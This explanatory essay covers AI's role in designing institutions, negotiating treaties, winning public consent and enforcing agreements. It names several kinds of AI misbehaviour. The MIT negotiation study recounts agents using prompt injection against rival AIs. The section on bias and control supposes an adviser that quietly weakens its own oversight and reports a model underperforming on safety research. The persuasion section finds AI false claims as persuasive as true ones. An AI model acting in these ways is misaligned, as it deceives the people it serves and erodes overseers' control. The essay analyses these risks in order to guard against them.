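Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* (2026) describes what such tools could become. The simplest would interview 3 to 300 people separately, summarise where they agree and disagree, and revise a proposal until most of them could accept it. Forethought considers this fairly feasible with current technology.

Negotiation is harder because each party can gain by lying about what it would accept. Each would tell its own AI delegate what it wanted, and the delegates would negotiate through a neutral AI mediator that could use confidential information without revealing it. Suppose a seller would accept as little as 40 and a buyer would pay up to 60. If both tell the mediator the truth, it can propose the midpoint, 50. If the seller claims to need 55, the proposed price rises to 57.50. But if the buyer also lies and offers at most 45, the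 mediator finds no deal, even though both would have accepted any price between 40 and 60.

Forethought acknowledges that no design can always make honesty the best strategy without giving up some good deals. It also says that today's systems are not secure enough for high-stakes negotiations.

Another tool would match users confidentially. Each user would have a private profile of what they want and what they can offer, and the system would reveal only enough for two users to decide whether to talk. For example, two rival governments might each be willing to accept inspections if the other did, but might not want to be the first to propose them. A confidential match could get them talking without either having to publicly admit that it is willing.

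Two of the tools would make governance more transparent. One would compare an institution's internal records with its public claims without showing the records to anyone. Forethought's example is the British Post Office, which wrongly prosecuted hundreds of people because of a faulty computer system. The same approach might have helped METR, whose readers had to take its word about the evidence Anthropic redacted.

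The other, "charter tech", would read a constitution, company charter or treaty, predict who would gain power under it, and look for loopholes. It might have caught the voting loophole in MacAskill's draft AGI treaty.

Forethought warns that the same tools could help companies fix prices, criminals organise and small groups plot coups. Confidential matching is especially risky, since conspirators also need to find each other without any of them having to speak first. A loophole finder could show a would-be autocrat which rules to exploit. Forethought still favours developing some of the tools, because society may need them to get through the arrival of powerful AI safely and it expects somebody to build them anyway. It says that whether the benefits outweigh the harms is an open question.

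Waiting would keep these tools from some groups longer than others. Businesses have commercial reasons to adopt them, while Forethought expects governments, and diplomats in particular, to be slower. A cartel might have good negotiating software before the regulator meant to stop it does. This is a reason to start with the tools hardest to misuse, such as open facilitation and a loophole finder that everybody can use.

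### What takes years

Public bodies can adopt the software quickly. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) describes how California used AI to analyse public views on rebuilding after the 2025 Los Angeles fires. Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to help with more than 4,000 long responses about a land dispute.

Weinberg thinks the main obstacles are political and bureaucratic. Public bodies lack staff who can assess the tools, their contracts seldom give them an enforceable right to an audit, and no established international standard covers AI used in public deliberation. If 200 of 10,000 comments raise a problem in one neighbourhood, a summary may leave it out, and officials who cannot check the summary will not notice.

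Faster deliberation would also shorten only part of the process. The French climate assembly met from October 2019 to June 2020, and the main law based on its work followed in August 2021. If AI had made the assembly ten times as fast, the process would have taken about 15 months instead of 22. Officials could save more time by agreeing beforehand on how they will handle the result.

| Rule | What officials must do | Example |
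|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Nothing | vTaiwan in its first three years |
| Duty to reply | Say publicly what they accept and give reasons for rejecting the rest | Permanent assembly in German-speaking Belgium, since 2019 |
| Duty to hold a vote | Put the proposals to parliament or the public | Macron's promise, which he only partly kept |
| Binding public vote | Carry out the result | Ireland's 2018 abortion referendum, which followed an assembly |

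Making an assembly's recommendations binding is not always better than requiring a reply to them. Voters did not choose the assembly's members, and giving an AI-written statement automatic legal force would give people much more reason to manipulate the AI. A duty to reply within, say, two weeks is a modest commitment that a legislature could easily change later. Leaders may also accept this duty more readily before they know what an assembly will recommend.

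Some authorities already act on results without such a duty. Buergerrat's *2025 review* reports that Baden-Württemberg passed a major school reform that year after a citizens' forum, and that a Bavarian municipality planned to carry out almost all of its citizens' 73 recommendations. But Buergerrat promotes assemblies and chose these examples as success stories, and Pope's notes from a 2026 practitioners' webinar describe quick policy changes as rare.

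Trust also takes time to build, and a government is more likely to earn it with small decisions than in a crisis. It could run an AI mediator alongside a human one on a local question, publish both results, and let participants check how the system classified their views. DemocracyNext's *From Projects to Permanence* advises planning what follows a first assembly before its members meet. A country that already had trained staff and a pool of citizens drawn by lot could convene an assembly within the eight weeks in the opening example. The British online assembly took only three hours of each participant's time, though a real one would also need expert evidence.

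The software itself can wait, or governments can use today's versions and replace them later. They should keep the original opinions in a form that other systems can read, avoid long contracts, and test each new model on old consultations before relying on it. Weinberg would bar any tool that protects dissenting views less well than human summarisers do. Governments can add that requirement to their purchasing rules now, before the models that must meet it exist.

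## Leaving institutional design to future AI

Today's deliberation software mostly helps people state their views and find common ground. People who want to delegate institutional design to AI hope later systems will do far more, such as devising voting rules for new agencies, foreseeing how governments might cheat, and finding terms that rivals can accept. AI is much closer to doing some of these tasks than others.

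### Six tasks

| Task | Example | What people can check soon | What they cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding options | Ways to divide votes in an AI agency | Whether an option meets stated conditions | Whether it treats everyone fairly |
| Predicting effects | Whether labs would report honestly | Forecasts for the next few months | Effects over decades |
| Drafting | A clause on inspections | Contradictions and gaps in the arithmetic | Whether a vague phrase is wise |
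| Bargaining | Trading inspections for chips | Whether both sides accept | Whether one side gave up too much |
| Winning consent | A ratification vote | The count | Whether voters understood the question |
| Enforcing | Stopping a forbidden training run | Whether a recorded run exceeded the limit | Whether the limit still makes sense |

AI has advanced fastest where a computer can check the answer. It has recently solved famous open problems in mathematics, and *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that such breakthroughs have convinced industry insiders that superintelligence is imminent. A computer can check whether a proof is valid, so a model can make thousands of attempts and keep one that passes. Nobody can test thousands of versions of a constitution this way to see which ones still constrain a president who abuses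 power.

Parts of institutional design resemble mathematics. MacAskill's draft treaty for an AGI project has nine founders, so there are 512 combinations of founders voting yes. A program can check each one and list those that could choose the AI's principles, but it cannot determine how much power the United States ought to have.

In 2025, Raphael Koster and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the closest thing to a laboratory test of AI as a designer of institutions. Players in a game received resources from a shared pool and could either keep them or return them with interest. The researchers trained neural networks to imitate human players, then had another AI system use these imitations to test rules for sharing the pool. It found a rule that was more generous when the pool was full and temporarily gave less to players who kept too much. With real players, this rule outperformed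 the standard ones.

The researchers then studied the rule and wrote a similar one that they could explain, which players liked better. This is an encouraging sign that AI could find ideas and people could turn them into something they understand. But the researchers had told the system what to maximise, and the players, unlike governments, could not leave the game, bribe the designer or build a rival pool.

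Prediction is harder outside a game. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which compares human and AI forecasts, found that its best human forecasters still beat the best model. It expected models to catch up around the end of 2026. Forecasters can build a track record on questions that resolve within months, but an institution's effects may take twenty years to appear, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

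The most ambitious official plan for AI drafting is from the United Arab Emirates, which announced in April 2025 that it would use AI to help write and amend its laws, and expected this to make lawmaking 70% faster. The quality of a law is harder to measure than the speed of drafting it, because it becomes clear only when people with good lawyers try to get round the law. The experiments with simulated court cases suggest that AI applies existing rules consistently, which is a different skill from choosing new ones.

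AI systems can already bargain with each other. In 2025 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT ran a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then held more than 180,000 negotiations. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, though dominant ones were especially good at claiming value for themselves. Some agents used prompt injection, hiding instructions to the other side's AI in an ordinary message. An AI negotiating a treaty could be tricked this way into making large concessions before anyone noticed.

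In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that AI delegates could also share secrets, agree on a deal, report only the deal and forget the rest. A human diplomat who learns a rival's lowest acceptable offer cannot choose to forget it. Both governments would still need proof that the AI delegates had forgotten the secrets.

### Consent won by persuasion

AI could also help win public support for a new institution, and recent evidence suggests it would be very good at this. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a persuader. A typical conversation in the first experiment lasted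 14 minutes.

AI moved people about 13 points towards the proposal, while elite debaters moved them 8.3 points and ordinary people moved them 4.7. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. Coaching with the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve their results. In a separate experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers.

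AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37.

This could be a respectable way to win consent, since people often change their minds when they learn more. But false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and when a persuader made more false claims, participants were hardly better at noticing them. So people could leave such a conversation feeling well informed when they were not.

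AI's average effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months. This decline is a serious problem for a vote that happens once.

Suppose 45% of voters support a treaty and 55% oppose it. Of the participants who opposed a proposal and then talked to AI, 48% ended up supporting it. If every opponent of the treaty had such a conversation just before a referendum and responded the same way, support would reach about 71%. Most of that shift might disappear within a year, but the treaty would still be in force. No campaign could hold 14-minute conversations with every opponent, and people who volunteer for paid surveys may not respond as other voters do. But even a much smaller campaign could swing a close vote.

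A second vote several months later would be one safeguard, because it would give the effects of temporary persuasion time to fade. But it would also lengthen the human part of the lead time, which AI cannot shorten. Where there isn't enough time for a second vote, governments could at least limit the length and speed of messages from official chatbots and publish every claim the chatbots make. Private campaigns would be much harder to control.

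### AI that enforces treaties

A government that signs an AI agreement may later order its own AI systems to break the agreement. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes building agents that follow their government's instructions unless doing so would breach a chosen treaty. If a minister ordered such an agent to start a training run the treaty forbids, it would refuse and continue its other work.

A state acts through its soldiers, officials and engineers, some of whom may refuse an illegal order or tell a journalist about it. As governments hand more work to AI, replacing these people with agents that obey every order would remove that check, and rivals would have less reason to trust the state's promises. Agents that reliably refused to break a treaty could restore some of that trust.

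The other side would need to know that the agent it tested was the one in use. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the model in sealed hardware that can confirm this, but caution that existing chips may not be secure enough against a determined state. They think making current systems refuse to violate agreements is probably feasible after a few years of serious research. For much more capable systems, it may be as hard as alignment in general. A government could also keep a second set of agents that were not built to comply with the treaty.

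MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a stronger version in which independent "treaty bots" would verifiably enforce an agreement between two parties. The bots would hold a winner to an agreement to share even if it no longer wanted to, but a mistaken agreement could also last indefinitely, even if both parties came to regret it.

Bad treaties usually end because people stop obeying them. In 1494 Spain and Portugal divided the lands they expected to find beyond Europe along a line in the Atlantic. They knew very little about what lay on either side, and nobody asked the people who lived there. England, France and the Netherlands ignored the line, and Spain and Portugal themselves abandoned it in 1750. If an AI had enforced the treaty fully and indefinitely, countries could not have escaped it by disobeying.

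If the parties to a treaty could switch off its enforcer together, two powerful members could agree to drop their promise to a third country that the treaty protects. A safer design would give everyone the treaty protects a say in changing it, make the enforcer's authority expire unless they renewed it, and limit the enforcer to refusing orders and reporting breaches. Moorhouse would also require people to show that they understand a long-lasting deal before making it. This would be especially valuable when an AI had written the terms.

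### Bias, control and public acceptance

An AI adviser might not want what its users want. An adviser that preferred less supervision could design an oversight board with a quorum slightly too high for the board to meet often, and every clause would look reasonable. *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify".

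People who favour delegation can reply that nobody has to trust one adviser, because several models from different companies could examine each draft and people could choose between competing versions. If each of three models had a 10% chance of missing a loophole and their mistakes were independent, all three would miss it once in a thousand drafts. But if the models were trained on the same texts and shared a blind spot, the figure could stay close to 10%. The reply is therefore strongest for the parts of a design that ordinary software or a human lawyer can also check.

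Even a perfectly obedient AI adviser might serve its owner better than the public. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI companies could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone has equal access to the models. A company could gain power in the same way by shaping the constitutional advice its models give. In *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball 2026), the head of OpenAI's Strategic Futures team describes its central question as how to restructure free society while preserving individual rights and agency. This is a good question, but OpenAI has a large commercial interest in the answer.

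AI companies already have a great deal of influence over the rules that govern them. On 29 September 2026, their executives signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), each company's board would oversee its own audits, and no government body would receive reports or punish violations.

Governments could require any company whose model advises on public institutions to disclose the model's instructions, and give opponents of a proposal access to equally good models. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest building AI that refuses to help with extreme attempts to gain power, even legal ones. If rivals could verify that a country's AI behaved this way, they could better judge the threat that country posed. Getting advice from competing companies' models helps less when the companies share an interest, as they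 might in rules that keep newcomers out.

The public may reject an AI's design even if it is good. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that people who know how persuasive AI can be will become stubborn and dismiss sound arguments along with manipulative ones. They hope AI systems could earn trust through accurate forecasts and other answers that people can later check, and that this trust might carry over to more contested subjects. It should carry over only partly, because a model can predict elections well and still give bad advice about who should be allowed to vote.

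It would be better to give people a design they can understand and a real chance to refuse it. The players in Koster's game preferred a rule that people could explain. A citizens' assembly could compare an AI's proposal with one written by people, without knowing which is which, and send the one it prefers to parliament. This would take longer than accepting the AI's first answer, but the result would be easier to defend.

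These safeguards all rely on people keeping the final say, which they could lose without deciding to give it up. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states have served human interests largely because they needed human participation. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less need to keep its workers content. Each ministry might have good reason to follow its AI adviser, since ministries that didn't would fall behind, and after ten years perhaps nobody could govern without one.

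### The dispute of November 2026

This possibility became a public argument on 25 November 2026, when the news outlet Axios published Mills's report. People familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions had told her that some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that once AI is demonstrably safer than people, insisting on human control causes deaths.

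Mills connected this view to past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei told the *New York Times* that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in life-critical cases. In a 2024 essay, he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. He also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

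Leaders of rival companies had already spoken against a handover, though without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball had given a lecture at Harvard in October on what he calls the industry's "silent consensus", the belief that AI will take increasing control of governments and companies. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that Ball thinks people in the industry hold this belief because the outcome seems inevitable to them, whether or not they like it. He published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), a week before the Axios report.

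An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei replied the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender free will and insisting that AI remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He compared handing control to AI with accepting autocracy, where faster decisions would not justify giving up self-determination.

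Amodei mainly argued that Axios had confused AI governing society with AI completing a task. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he thinks it is clearly desirable in many cases for AI to drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish. He also said it may make sense to slow or stop some uses, including AI that builds more powerful AI by itself. He accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products.

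Axios stood by its reporting. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his previous remarks. The journalist Garrison Lovely's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026) made a different objection, that nobody had voted for the attempt to build AI that can replace people, and that nobody would. Castro observes that the executives may disagree less in practice than their rhetoric suggests. None of them is impartial, since they also compete for customers and investors, and Anthropic had gone public only the week before.

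Amodei's distinction is useful, but institutional design falls on both sides of it. An AI that drafts the voting rules for a new agency is completing a task, yet those rules will help determine who governs. People keep control of the outcome only if they can understand the draft, change it and reject it. If officials have two days to approve a text that only an AI has read in full, they have handed the AI a governing decision.

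### A convention at the start of the explosion

Between designing everything now and leaving it all to AI, there is a compromise that uses AI's help at the last moment when people could still direct it. In January 2026 Forethought published MacAskill's *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, a short working paper on an idea he did not plan to pursue further. The plan has four steps:

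1. The United States promises in advance to pause the development of its most advanced AI for one month when an intelligence explosion begins.
2. A panel of leading experts decides when that moment has come. Technical benchmarks, AI investment and economic data guide the panel but do not bind it.
3. The United States calls a convention. Other countries can send delegates if they verifiably pause too and avoid hostile acts such as stealing AI models.
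4. The delegates use AI to help them draft treaties on everything that the explosion is about to change.

The convention's broad agenda includes limits on further AI development, new weapons, resources in space and the oceans, rights for digital beings, and ways to preserve democracy when AI can replace soldiers and police. MacAskill wants a single convention because these issues affect each other and would all become urgent at about the same time. The convention could also deal with problems nobody has thought of yet.

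The threshold must come before AI poses a serious risk of takeover and while other countries still have leverage over the leading one, for example because they make equipment it needs. But it must also come late enough for politicians to see that an intelligence explosion is near and for AI to be really useful to the delegates. Both conditions may hold for only a few months, and there may be no time when they both do.

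MacAskill likes the plan partly because it turns a gradual change into a definite event. Politicians find it hard to respond to change that speeds up slightly every month, but a date gives them something to prepare for and campaigners something to demand. A month is also a modest request, and governments could extend it if the talks needed longer.

He answers several objections. Narrower treaties, such as those on nuclear weapons, ozone and chemical weapons, have done better than the League of Nations and the United Nations, which were weak. The United States might prefer to race ahead, but a pause would make rivals less likely to steal its models, cut off its supplies or attack. American leaders might also fear that an intelligence explosion could weaken their own position. If the United States later became strong enough to ignore the treaties, it might still keep them, or the convention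 could assign further AI development to an international project.

The reply about American incentives is plausible, but current policy is evidence against it. Kornbluh reports that President Trump said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" AI. The companies may be more willing to accept limits. Amodei accepts that AI development may need them, and Castro notes that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis have all backed calls for greater caution. MacAskill also suggests that machine learning researchers could refuse to keep working past the threshold unless the government honoured its promise, though this threat stops being effective once AI can do their jobs.

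### Where the convention could fail

MacAskill concedes that the plan would not help if the whole explosion took days or weeks, which he thinks very unlikely. Even in a slower explosion, delegates might arrive after much of it was over, so he suggests having the pause begin automatically when the panel declares the threshold. The panel itself could still delay. If AI research were running at ten times today's pace, a month of argument would allow as much progress as ten months do now.

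A narrow lead would be just as dangerous. MacAskill expects the leader to be more than a month ahead, but even a lead of six months at today's pace could disappear during the pause. A rival that kept working at ten times today's pace would close the gap in about 18 days, before the convention ended. At five times, it would need about 36 days. The United States would therefore want China to join the pause, and inspectors would have to confirm that it had.

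The threshold may be the weakest part, because everyone will know what follows from crossing it. A lab in the middle of a valuable training run would have good reason to argue that the threshold had not been crossed. METR and Anthropic could disagree about a warning threshold even when no pause depended on it. A panel that governments and companies did not trust would face far worse disputes. The panel might also declare an intelligence explosion too early and waste the world's one prepared response, or keep waiting for a dramatic event while smaller dangers accumulated.

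The month would be very crowded. Ten treaties of 90 pages each would take a delegate 30 hours to read once, at two minutes a page. AI could summarise them, but the delegates would then be voting on treaties they knew only from summaries. They would probably do better to agree on a few urgent limits and a procedure for settling the rest.

The treaties would also not bind anyone when the month ended, because legislatures would still have to ratify them while the labs went back to work. Even the UN Charter, after years of wartime drafting, took four months to enter into force. At ten times today's pace, AI research would make more than three years' progress in that time. Governments would have to apply the most important limits provisionally or continue the pause until ratification.

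Countries other than the United States may also dislike the terms. MacAskill expects the United States to make the final decisions, because he doubts it would accept anything else. Delegates from other countries would only advise on rules that could govern their countries for centuries. Those countries would have more influence if they negotiated the convention's voting rules now, while American companies still depend on their chips and equipment.

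### What the convention needs in advance

MacAskill thinks the strongest alternative to the convention is to regulate each subject as soon as possible. He prefers the convention because people would know more by then and have better AI to help them. He also expects that planning a convention would encourage early work, much as drafters do most of the work on a constitution before the formal meeting. Although his plan postpones decisions, a good deal would still have to be built before the convention.

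| Needed beforehand | Why it cannot wait for the month |
|---|---|
| A panel with members, a voting rule and access to lab records | It has to act before the month begins |
| Legal power to order a pause | A lab could ignore a request |
| Inspectors and a list of large data centres | Each side must know that the other has stopped |
| Rules on who attends and who votes | Arguing about procedure could use up the month |
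| Draft treaties with competing versions of the hardest clauses | Delegates need something to amend |
| AI tools that every delegation has tested | Nobody will trust an unfamiliar adviser in a crisis |
| A way to apply the results at once | Ratification would take longer than the pause |

Some treaty drafts already exist, including the one by Scher and colleagues and *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. *A Tentative Draft* notes that the START treaty on nuclear arms took nine years to negotiate. Both drafts favour strict limits, so delegates would also need drafts that represent people who want AI development to continue under supervision. AI could write those quickly, even today.

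Legal power to order a pause is further off. The White House commitment gives no public body a role, so Congress would have to pass a law authorizing someone to stop the labs when the panel declares that the threshold has been reached. The law should also say what happens if the delegates have not agreed by the thirty-first day. If the labs can restart, whichever country is ahead has a reason to stall. If the pause continues until the delegates agree or vote to end it, that country has a reason to bargain, but it will be much less willing to promise a pause at all.
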